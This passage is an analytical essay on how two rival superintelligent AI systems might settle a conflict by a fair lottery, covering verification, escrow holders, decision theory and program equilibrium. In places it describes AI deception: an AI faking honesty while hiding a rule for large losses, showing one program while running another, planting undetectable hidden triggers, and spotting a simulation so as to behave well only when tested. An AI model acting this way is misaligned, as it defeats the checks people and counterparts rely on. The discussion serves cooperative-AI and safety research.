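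### Whether rivals can verify disarmament

Arms inspectors have usually relied on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could tell missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and trained experts could check the results independently. The paper finds no comparable method for detecting what harm an AI system might do. Researchers are trying to make the inner workings of neural networks understandable, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

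Patell and Guest argue that a rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are either unable or disinclined to attack, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. The first claim is hard to establish because users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Anyone with a copy of the model can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse, so a system that passes inspection may not stay harmless. Establishing the second claim might require inspectors to track most of a country's computing hardware.

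A lottery might need less than this. If A has given up the machines that run its programs, B does not have to know how those programs would behave, and inspectors can at least count machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical tools for verification are not yet feasible, but that physical inspection of data centres and other forms of access can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, is more cautious and finds little clarity about how to combine checks so that they cover each other's weaknesses without adding new ones.

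A count of machines would miss some of the means to fight, because AI systems can invent weapons and design other AI systems. Patell and Guest point out that a guarantee might have to cover a system's inventions as well as its own actions, and would also have to stop a harmless system from building a dangerous successor. They suggest that each generation could agree to help build the next only if the next carried the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely difficult, and worry that developers could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent. A and B may find it simpler to surrender their laboratories and factories along with their weapons.

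AI could make some kinds of verification easier. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that a system could become more trustworthy by committing to erase private information it receives. An inspector built this way could examine A's secret weapons, report only whether A had deposited them, and then erase what it had learned about how they work. This would ease the earlier problem of weapons that lose their value once a rival learns about them, as long as B could confirm the erasure.

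The same report calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". A might commit to rejecting any lottery that gave it less than a 60 percent chance of winning, which would force B to choose between bad odds and war. Baliga and Sjöström model this kind of bargaining and find that war may result if both sides succeed in committing themselves to incompatible demands.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) studies a milder commitment, an AI agent that cannot betray the other party. This restriction makes its owner's cooperation believable even if nobody knows what the owner wants. The paper first assumes that the other party can see which kind of AI the owner has chosen, then relaxes this assumption. A and B cannot take such visibility for granted. The paper's commitment also binds only one party, whereas a lottery needs both to disarm. If only A gave up its weapons, B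 could fight a war it was sure to win, worth 0.64, instead of accepting a lottery draw worth 0.5.

### Who holds the escrow when only two powers remain

The hardest question about escrow is who can serve as the third party, which Dai (2008) raised in *trade or merge?*. He imagined groups of minds merging by rewriting themselves to pursue a common goal, with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the agreement. He thought the merging might stop when only two groups were left, because nobody else would remain to fill that role.

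A and B could try to build a new AI to enforce the result. Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new AI while building it than to prove what code an existing AI was running. In the AI Futures scenario, three rival systems design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce their division of space. They need nearly a year to manufacture enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed connections between the remaining chips. They lift the limits on connections once auditors can check that servers are not training AI, and gradually bring the data centres back into use. The rivals end up fairly sure, but not certain, that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1's goals. The story is not evidence that such an AI would work, but the delay is a realistic problem because A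 and B would have to deter each other while they built theirs.

Deterrence is expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought the country might then have to consider starting a war at the moment that favored it most. Powell shows that a side can prefer to attack if permanent deterrence costs enough.

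The holder might keep the stake for itself. If that left both sides with nothing, A and B would still prefer the lottery to war as long as the chance of the holder doing this was below 36 percent. They could therefore accept a quite unreliable holder if its faults were accidental. Deliberate faults are harder to guard against, because each side would gain by secretly designing the holder to favour itself. Each would have to check the other's work on the holder as carefully as it checked the other's weapons.

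An off-switch could limit the holder's power. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes that human governments let an international body control advanced computing and AI models, but keep collective off-switches in case the body tries to seize power. In a lottery, if A could use the switch alone, it could lose the draw and then renege by threatening to turn off the holder. Requiring both sides' consent would prevent this, but a holder that wanted to keep the stake could then offer the loser slightly more than the consolation share to withhold consent.

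A device could instead destroy most of the stake if either side disobeyed the result. A loser that kept a 10 percent share and was still at full strength would accept the result if a war would leave the victor with no more than about 14 percent of the stock, so the device would have to destroy about 86 percent. It would have to react to a refusal to hand over resources as well as to an attack, because otherwise A could keep its half.

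With this device, neither side would need to disarm, but an accident could destroy nearly everything. A lottery with a 10 percent consolation share is worth 0.41, so both sides would still prefer it to war if the chance of a total loss were below about 22 percent. They would also have to be sure the loser could not disable the device or use it for blackmail. A loser with little left could threaten to set it off unless the winner gave up more.

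Computer chips could impose milder penalties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips that can check whether their owners are following agreed rules. In one version, the chips only verify compliance, and states punish violations by other means, probably including no longer complying themselves. That threat would do little to deter a side that had just lost everything. A lottery would need chips that enforced the result directly, for instance by refusing to run the loser's programs. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

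Weaker outside powers, if there were any, might act as guarantors. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that foreign aid or access to loans can help keep the peace by increasing what one side can commit to give the other. But an outsider would have to supply resources equal to about 57 percent of the stake to keep a fully armed A from fighting after it lost the toss.

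The outsider could instead promise to fight for the winner. With a 10 percent consolation share, A would accept defeat only if its chance of winning a fight fell to about 1.6 percent. If each side's chance is proportional to its strength, the outsider would have to be 62 times as strong as A. If it is proportional to the square of its strength, the outsider would have to be about seven times as strong. An outsider with that much power could take the stake from both A and B. A much weaker one might be enough if A and B had already disarmed, but it would then be the strongest power left, and they would have to trust it as they would any other escrow holder.

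## Agents that honour a lost draw because of how they decide

A and B would not need an escrow holder if each could count on the other to accept a loss. Suppose both keep their weapons and toss a fair coin for everything. Nothing external then makes the loser comply, so any reason to comply has to come from how it makes decisions.

### Why reneging pays whatever the other side does

Suppose first that A always picks the act with the best consequences from that moment on. It signs the agreement, but if it loses the draw it goes to war, which it expects to be worth 0.32. If B would honour a loss, A can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66 from signing. B gets nothing if it loses and has to fight for its prize if it wins, so it can expect only 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16.

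| | B honours a loss | B reneges on a loss |
|---|---|---|
| **A honours a loss** | 0.50 to each | 0.16 to A, 0.66 to B |
| **A reneges on a loss** | 0.66 to A, 0.16 to B | 0.32 to each |

Deciding whether to honour a lost draw is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If side B foresees that side A will renege, the draw is worth no more to B than an ordinary war, so B refuses to take part. A then misses out on a lottery worth 0.5 because it would take its best option after a loss.

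### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case, with no coin toss, in which an agent that chooses moment by moment does badly. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this version. You are dying of thirst in a desert and have no money with you. A driver who predicts people almost perfectly finds you, and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 once you arrive. He can't force you to pay. An agent that chooses moment by moment would keep the money, since by then it has had the ride. The driver foresees this and leaves it in the desert.

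The loser of a draw is in a similar position to the hitchhiker. B agreed to the toss because it expected A to accept a loss, and once A has lost, A's choice can no longer affect that agreement. But a hitchhiker who pays is still far better off than if the driver had never stopped. A loser that complies ends up with 0, when refusing the lottery would have given it 0.32, and all it received in return was a chance of winning that is now gone. An agent that repays benefits it has actually received would pay the driver but might still fight B.

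### Resolute choice and constrained maximization

The philosopher Edward McClennen distinguished three ways of handling a series of choices. A myopic chooser considers each choice on its own. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and avoids any plan it would abandon. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even at a step where another act would suit its preferences better.

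In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), McClennen describes sophisticated choosers who would pay an entrepreneur a modest fee to do something they could do better themselves. An escrow holder provides such a service. A and B would each give up as much as 0.18 in utility to have one, but two resolute agents that could recognise each other would not have to give up any.

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier both argued that sticking to such a plan is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), they hold that a rational agent deliberates in whichever way best serves its concerns, and that a habit of choosing the best act does not always serve them best.

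The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates resolute choice with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money will reach your account in the morning, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. If you know this, you probably cannot form the intention. A resolute agent can form it because it will carry out the plan, so it receives the million dollars, drinks the toxin and is ill for a day. Many philosophers find it absurd to call drinking the toxin rational, and the encyclopedia reports no general agreement.

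Gauthier's version is better suited to a contest between two agents because it depends on what the other agent is like. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards agents who share it, because this brings the highest utility one can get in dealing with them. Second, once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier called such an agent a constrained maximizer. If A is a constrained maximizer, it honours a loss to B only if it expects that B would have honoured a loss to A. If B is a known cheat, A refuses the draw and gets 0.32 from war instead of 0.16 from the draw.

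Standard theories of rational choice do not allow for this kind of constraint. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) observes that these theories treat a rule as only a maxim, which agents drop when following it no longer benefits them. People who reason this way must settle for a second-best outcome, which for A and B would be war or an expensive escrow.

### Counterfactual mugging

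Resolute choosers carry out plans they have made, but some agents would honour a lost draw without having planned to. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what you would do. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails.

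Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying loses $100. Nesov rules out easy reasons to pay by stipulating that you will never meet Omega again and that the coin was always going to land tails, so no copy of you in a parallel world is collecting the money.

The loser of a draw faces almost the same choice. Compared with going straight to war, a policy of honouring the result leaves A 0.68 better off if it wins the draw and 0.32 worse off if it loses, so the policy is worth 0.5 × 0.68 − 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.18 more than war. As in Nesov's case, all the benefit comes from an outcome that the loser knows did not happen.

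A's situation differs from that of Nesov's victim in two important ways. A agreed to the draw beforehand, whereas Nesov's victim hears of the game only after the toss and has had no chance to commit to anything. The victim also risks $100 for a chance at $10,000, whereas A stands to gain only about twice what it risks.

A commenter on Nesov's post offers a more ordinary version. While you are out, a friend spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 prize draw. He picks the losing ticket and asks you for the money. Another commenter agrees that you owe it, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. A third points out that you may pay just to keep the friendship. That reason doesn't apply to A, which has no friendship with B and will have no later draws to protect after losing everything.

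### Updateless agents

The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that the two most common decision theories give inconsistent answers to Omega. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory judges it by what it is evidence for. An agent using either theory would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand, but refuses when Omega asks for the money.

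In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai proposed a way to remove this conflict. He treats the agent as a program that takes everything it remembers and perceives as input and outputs a decision. The program considers every place in the world where its output matters, including places where someone else is predicting it, and picks the output with the best expected results overall. Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program that runs the agent once for each side of the coin. In one run the agent decides whether to pay, and in the other Omega predicts that decision, so a single output changes the agent's balance in both. The agent still counts both runs after learning how the coin landed. *Another attempt to explain UDT* makes the same point, that agreeing to pay wins more overall and learning the result of the coin toss does not change that total.

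McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version that works in two steps. Before looking at its input, the agent considers every policy *f*, meaning every possible rule for turning inputs into outputs, and calculates

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

where *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of the history *E* if the agent follows *f*, *U*(*E*) is the utility of that history, and the sum covers all possible histories. It picks the policy with the highest total. It then reads its input and does what that policy prescribes.

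In the lottery, the inputs that matter to A are "won" and "lost". Suppose B can tell which policy A follows. A policy of handing everything over after a loss is worth 0.5 to A, while a policy of fighting after a loss is worth 0.32, because B would refuse the draw. A therefore picks the policy of handing everything over, and follows it if the input is "lost".

An updateless agent need not be fair or trustworthy in general. If B would agree to the draw without checking how A decides, a policy of fighting after a loss is worth 0.66 to A, and an updateless A chooses that policy. It honours a loss only if its policy of doing so affects whether B agrees.

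### Altering oneself before the draw

An agent that chooses moment by moment can reach the same result by changing itself. Before B decides whether to accept the draw, A could rewrite itself so that it will comply if it loses. The value of doing this depends on B:

| B's behaviour | Value to A if it stays as it is | Value to A if it alters itself |
|---|---|---|
| B sees what A is like and agrees only if A will comply | 0.32 | 0.50 |
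| B agrees whatever A is like | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| B refuses whatever A is like | 0.32 | 0.32 |

A gains by altering itself only if B can see the change and would respond to it, and only if A makes the change before B commits. If B has already agreed without checking, the change leaves A 0.16 worse off.

Instead of adopting a new decision theory, A might be able to give itself an aversion to breaking this one promise, strong enough to outweigh the 0.32 it could expect from fighting. The aversion would have to be to the broken promise itself, because if A only arranged to feel something unpleasant when it broke its word, it could delete the feeling after losing and then fight.

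In general, B needs to know that A will not undo the change. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies the related AI safety problem of ensuring that a system able to rewrite itself has no motive to remove its safeguards. He sketches basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

A change made this way also leaves a gap that an agent updateless from the start would not have. Suppose A alters itself on Monday, but B agreed to a draw because of a prediction it made by studying Sunday's copy of A. On Monday, A can no longer affect that prediction, so if A looks only at consequences, it would write an exception into the change and renege on that draw. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that people can ignore this problem, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to matter. AI systems could not assume the same, since a rival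 might have stolen an early copy.

### Being believed

A disposition to comply helps A only if B expects it and so is more likely to agree to a draw. Each time B agrees, A gets 0.18 more than from war if it is honest and 0.34 more if it is a cheat. A therefore does better by being honest only if honesty makes B at least 1.9 times as likely to agree. If B recognises honest agents and cheats equally well, B has to be right about 65 percent of the time for this to happen. Omega, whose prize is a hundred times the payment it asks for, would have to be right only 50.5 percent of the time.

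B is easier to persuade, because an honest B does better with the draw than with war if it thinks A is at least 47 percent likely to comply. B might think so merely because most AI systems of A's general type comply. But if B would agree for that reason alone, A gains nothing by complying and does better by breaking the agreement. A has a reason to comply only if B's judgement depends on what this particular A would do.

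A cheat would try to imitate an honest agent, perhaps by promising to comply, explaining updateless decision theory fluently and honouring a hundred small draws while it waited for a large one. B might not detect the cheat even by examining it, because the cheat could hide a separate rule for large losses in a part of itself that B did not understand. B therefore needs evidence that a cheat could not produce, such as proof of what code A runs.

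An honest A has good reason to make itself simple enough for B to understand, though it may have to reveal military secrets to do so. If honest agents can do this without giving up much, B can treat an agent that stays hard to read as a probable cheat. If no agent can do it, B can't tell honest agents from cheats, and neither kind can settle the conflict by lottery.

A's sincerity is also weak evidence that it will comply. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni suspects that people overestimate how far their intentions bind their later selves. If he is right, A might sincerely intend to comply, say so, and still fight after losing. B would have to find out what A will do after losing, which A itself may not know.

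### Is it irrational to comply?

McClennen sets out the objection that resolute choice is impossible because agents can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. On this view, those who try to be resolute end up behaving like myopic choosers. This may be true of many people, but it is less convincing for software, because a programmer could write McAllister's two-step procedure, and a system running it would act on the policy it had picked.

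Other critics accept that an agent could comply but deny that this would be rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz thinks the rational choice is to take both boxes, even though people who take only one almost always end up richer. In his view, the predictor rewards irrational people, and the reward does not make their choice rational.

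Parfit gave an example that counts against the second step of Gauthier's argument. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug is rational, but it doesn't follow that what the man says and does under its influence is rational. Likewise, A could be rational to give itself a disposition to comply and still act irrationally when it hands everything to B.

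DiGiovanni goes further and treats an agent before and after it gets new information as two decision-makers who happen to share values. On this view, the later one has no duty to carry out the earlier one's plan. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had pointed out that a hitchhiker stranded in the desert would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his own arm if he failed to pay the driver who rescued him, and asked why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies with a case in which your mother, who wants you to survive as much as you do, finds you safe in the city with the driver, who is frail and harmless. He demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because you are already safe.

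However, DiGiovanni agrees that the earlier agent should bind the later one if it can, and that it may even be reasonable for an agent to talk itself into updateless thinking in advance. Since A knows about the draw beforehand, DiGiovanni and McClennen could both advise it to make itself comply. They would disagree about an agent like Nesov's, which had no warning, or about a loser that had only promised to comply.

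*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to settle the dispute by treating such policies as commitments that an agent should make, whether or not the resulting acts are rational. The essay tests this on a case adapted from MacAskill, in which you can see a live bomb in the left-hand box, and taking the right-hand box would mean a few hours of cleaning. A long-dead predictor, which errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there only because it expected you to choose the right-hand box. An agent that would rather accept so small a risk than do the cleaning would have committed itself to the left-hand box, so it must now take that box and burn to death.

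Critics take this as proof that the policy is absurd. The lottery is in one respect a harder test, because an agent that stakes everything on a fair coin toss has an even chance of having to give it all up, while the bomb's victim has to be extremely unlucky.

### Discoveries that make war winnable

A might lose the draw and then, before handing anything over, invent a weapon that could defeat B with little loss to itself. If A foresaw this possibility, its policy should already cover it.

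Suppose either side, after losing, has a 10 percent chance of discovering a weapon that guarantees victory and destroys only 5 percent of the resources. A prize taken with this weapon is worth 0.95², or about 0.9. If both sides keep the right to fight after such a discovery, each has a 45 percent chance of winning the draw and keeping the prize, and a 5 percent chance of losing the draw and taking the prize back. The draw is then worth 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.495 to each side, compared with 0.5 if both give up that right. An exception for discoveries mostly moves the prize from one side to the other and destroys a little of it each time. A can gain from an exception that B doesn't know about, but if B can see it, A will have to give B better odds or a similar exception.

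An updateless agent that complies after such a discovery has still registered the new information. Dai gives the example of an agent forecasting the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. It changes its forecasts after every draw because a policy of adjusting them scores best. The same agent would not use the new weapon, because a policy of using it does worse.

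An agent may not have thought of the discovery at all. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that a race to commit first could push early AI systems into fixed policies before they understand their options. They suggest that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should work out what probabilities it would have started with had it known, and reconsider its plan using those probabilities.

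Whether a losing A should comply would depend on the discovery. If B was just as likely to have found the weapon, A would still have wanted both sides to comply, so it should comply now. But A might conclude that it had always been likely to win. If its chance of winning an ordinary war was above 78 percent, it would have refused a fair toss, and under this approach it could now fight.

In a discussion of the proposal, a reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. *Open-minded updatelessness* replies that the agent loses nothing in expectation, because it does what would have been best according to the probabilities it should have had. That may satisfy A, but B has to trust A to reconstruct those probabilities honestly when everything A owns depends on the answer. With a fair toss, B would still prefer the draw to war if the chance of A finding an excuse to revoke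 its commitment and then winning were below 36 percent.

A and B can reduce that chance by agreeing in advance on the few facts that would cancel the result, such as proof that one side rigged the toss. They can also make the handover fast, because once A has given up its laboratories and weapons, a new idea for winning the war is of little use to it.

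## Agreements enforced by verified code

B would accept a lottery if it could be sure that A would hand everything over after losing. Because A is software, it can give B a copy of the code that determines what it does as evidence, which no human leader can do. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied players that read each other's programs, mostly in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Tennenholtz's program equilibrium

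Caspar Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AI systems, describes a simple version of the dilemma in episode *49* of Filan's podcast (2026). Two strangers each choose between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other $3. Each gets $3 if both give and $1 if both take. But taking earns a player $1 more whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own money both take. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and taking "defecting".

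In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that chooses for them. Because programs can read other programs as text, each can examine the other before choosing. Tennenholtz has both players submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, the two copies cooperate and each player gets $3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

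Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. For A and B, that minimum is the war value of 0.32. The theorem doesn't extend to every lottery that both prefer to war, because his programs make their random choices separately and a lottery needs exactly one side to give way. Suppose A and B each toss a private coin to decide whether to claim everything or give way, and keep their own halves if both give way. They go to war a quarter of the time, and each side's expected value is about 0.39, compared with 0.5 under a lottery.

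With a shared coin, one side claims exactly when the other gives way. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Kalai and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for correlated play, in which the players' choices can depend on a common random event. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proves another version for programs that receive the same random sequence. A and B could generate such a sequence with the coin-tossing methods described earlier.

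### Cooperation between programs that differ

Cooperation that depends on identical code is fragile, because a trivial difference makes the two programs defect against each other. Oesterheld's interview with Filan gives the examples of an extra space in the text and a program written as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand, as A and B could, can agree on an exact text. But the text would have to include everything that decides how each side acts, and two AI systems from different developers will not have the same code throughout.

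Looking for a few reassuring features is no better. Oesterheld recalls a programming tournament from around 2014 in which many entries checked whether their opponent contained a particular word. He thinks the winner contained the words they were looking for and defected anyway.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as the system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though what each needs to prove about the other depends on what the other can prove about it.

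They succeed because of Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this by examining the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. The argument also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that use different proof systems.

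Real programs cannot search forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which looks only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the limit is large enough. Around 95 percent of the roughly 100 computer science students and faculty the researchers asked guessed that the copies would defect.

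Critch and colleagues also consider CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. CUPOD never takes advantage of a cooperator, but two copies with large proof-search limits defect against each other. The reasoning is the same as for DUPOC, with cooperation and defection swapped: a proof that both defect would make both defect, so such a proof exists and both find it. A program that defects when it can prove that its own cooperation would be met with defection also defects against a copy of itself. A and B would therefore risk war if they told their programs to honour the result unless they had proof of bad faith, so the safe default is to fight unless there is proof of good faith.

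These results are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues could only conjecture what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, though each program is just a few lines long. Four years later, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues reported settling the question with computer-checked proofs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

In another approach, a program runs the other program instead of proving anything about it. If both programs did only this, the simulations would never end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the loop by having the program cooperate outright with some small probability, and otherwise do what the other program does against it. He compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

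Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, set the chance of unconditional cooperation at 1 percent, so a chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average. Two such programs always cooperate with each other, because the last simulation cooperates and every program above it copies the one below. The small chance of unconditional cooperation costs little and does not make defection worthwhile. With the payoffs above, a program that always defects averages $1.03 against this one, far less than the $3 from cooperating.

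### A program for the lottery

A and B could each submit this program:

```
Read the other side's program.
Search for a proof, up to k characters long, that it will
hand over everything if it loses the shared coin toss
against this program.
If the search finds no proof, fight.
If the search finds a proof, read the coin:
    after a win, take the other side's resources;
    after a loss, hand over everything.
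```

Two copies obey the coin if *k* is large enough, for the same reason that two copies of DUPOC cooperate. A proof that both obey would lead each to obey, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both searches find it. Each side then has an even chance of getting everything, which is worth 0.5 to it.

Suppose B submits this program and A is free to submit anything. If B's program finds a proof that A's program will hand over everything after a loss, A ends up with nothing half the time and at most the whole stock the other half, so its expected value is at most 0.5. If B's program finds no proof, B fights, and A's best response is to fight back, which gives it 0.32. So no program gives A more than the lottery program does.

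| Program A submits | What B's program does | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| The lottery program | Obeys the coin | 0.50 |
| A different program that provably obeys the coin | Obeys the coin | 0.50 |
| One that accepts a win and fights after a loss | Fights | 0.32 |
| One that obeys only a coin with 60% odds for A | Fights | 0.32 |
| One that would obey, but is too tangled for a proof | Fights | 0.32 |

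War also remains an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues show that if neither side can gain by changing its act in the original game, neither can gain by replacing a program that always performs that act. If B's program always fights, A gets 0.32 whether it submits the lottery program or one that always fights back. So A risks nothing by submitting the lottery program, provided its proof system is sound.

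A could do better than 0.5 only against a B that hands over a lost stake without checking A's program. Barasz and colleagues designed the program PrudentBot to exploit such opponents. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. A lottery program with a similar second condition would still abide by the coin toss against a copy of itself, but it would renege against a B that complied unconditionally.

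### What the submitted program has to control

The lottery program works because the game gives A no further choice once it has submitted a program. A does whatever the program outputs, but nothing in this argument makes the loser want to comply.

Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs needs no authority to carry out the acts they select. His model treats each program's output as the player's act. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) observes that much later work on cooperation between AI systems also assumes that agents can credibly commit to running particular code.

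The table above assumes that A cannot replace its program after the draw. Otherwise, A could submit the lottery program and, if it loses, switch to one that fights. Both sides would then be back in the earlier dilemma, where reneging is the better choice whatever the other side does. The program must therefore control all of A's forces from before the draw until the handover is complete, and A must be unable to edit, bypass or disable it. An updateless agent would leave the program in place voluntarily, but B would need evidence that A is updateless.

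### Showing one program and running another

*Proof of Collusion*, an online essay of self-described unfinished ideas, includes a comment by Nisan Stiennon on this gap. An AI could write DUPOC, show it to another AI as its own source code, wait for the other to cooperate, and then defect. The other AI's proofs about DUPOC would be correct, but DUPOC would not be making the decision. Stiennon suggests that secure enclaves, secure boot and audits of chip factories could together close the gap.

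A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that can run a program without interference from the rest of the machine and sign a statement identifying that program. Secure boot lets a machine start only with software that carries an approved signature. Both depend on the chip having no hidden circuits, so inspectors would also have to audit its manufacture. Each superintelligence would have reason to doubt any chip the other had designed alone.

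Even a perfect enclave proves only that a certain program is running on a certain chip. A could run the lottery program there and command its missiles from somewhere else. B needs to know that the missiles will accept commands only from that chip and that A has no other missiles, so B must again inspect weapons and search for hidden forces.

If each weapon were connected to a protected controller, inspectors would need to understand only a short program and the machinery around it, not A itself. The controller would carry out A's orders in peacetime, but if A lost the lottery it would obey only B. It would act as an escrow agent too simple to have plans of its own. The arrangement could still fail if A had built a second way to fire the weapons or could replace the controllers faster than B could react.

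A and B would also have to install the controllers without giving either side even a brief advantage, just as they would when putting weapons into escrow. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that AI systems could disarm by taking turns committing to lines of code that rule out some of their options. Determining whether a safe order of steps exists is computationally hard in general.

Critch and colleagues describe how organisations might use inspection in a similar way. Representatives of two organisations examine each other's rules, culture and staff, then attach their findings to a signed prediction that both will cooperate. If each organisation already has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, the prediction is self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues stress that this "cooperative affidavit" is not a contract and adds no enforcement. It would help A and B if each was waiting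 for assurance about the other, but not if either could and wanted to switch policies after losing.

### When the program is a neural network

The proofs are easiest when the code is short and written to be understood. A superintelligence may instead be a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. B could have a copy of A's weights and still be unable to tell what A wants or what it would do after losing everything. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large network may be difficult or impossible. DUPOC would therefore defect against such an opponent, even a well-meaning one.

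Cryptography can address a narrower problem by proving that a particular network produced a particular output. This would stop A from secretly substituting another network for that calculation. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that existing methods could handle networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. They expected large improvements. Even a faster proof would show only which network ran, and B needs to know what that network will do in a situation it has not yet met.

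*Proof of Collusion* describes a future in which an AI could also prove facts about its own decisions using zero-knowledge proofs. These convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so A could prove that it would obey the coin without revealing its military secrets. According to the essay, methods for proving facts about neural networks are underdeveloped, and an AI could rewrite itself to look trustworthy while adding a hidden trigger that no feasible amount of computing could find. A reader replied that proofs about whole networks will probably arrive only after the most dangerous period of AI development, if humanity survives it.

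Simulation avoids the need for proofs. Cooper and colleagues recommend it for opponents that are hard to interpret, since B can run a network without understanding it. In their construction, a simulated program cannot tell that it is in a simulation, so it cannot behave well only when tested. To achieve the same, B would have to convince its copy of A that the copy had really lost the toss and that its weapons were real. A superintelligence might notice a flaw in the simulation and hand over the simulated resources but keep the real ones. A would also be reluctant to give B a complete copy of itself, as with a simulated war.

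However, B does not need certainty. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* once it can prove that the other program will cooperate with at least that probability. When *q* is at least a half, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. If A and B each had a 90 percent chance of honouring a loss, the lottery would still be worth 0.48 to each, well above the 0.32 from war. This is reassuring if the remaining 10 percent reflects only the difficulty of understanding a complicated system, but much less so if it comes from parts of the network that the other side had a chance to design.

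### Automatic contracts and physical assets

Smart contracts can already enforce some agreements automatically. A smart contract is a program that a network of computers runs jointly, and it can hold digital assets and transfer them when its conditions are met. If A and B were contesting only entries on a ledger that neither controlled, they could assign everything to such a contract, toss the coin and let the program credit the winner. The loser would have no way to stop the transfer.

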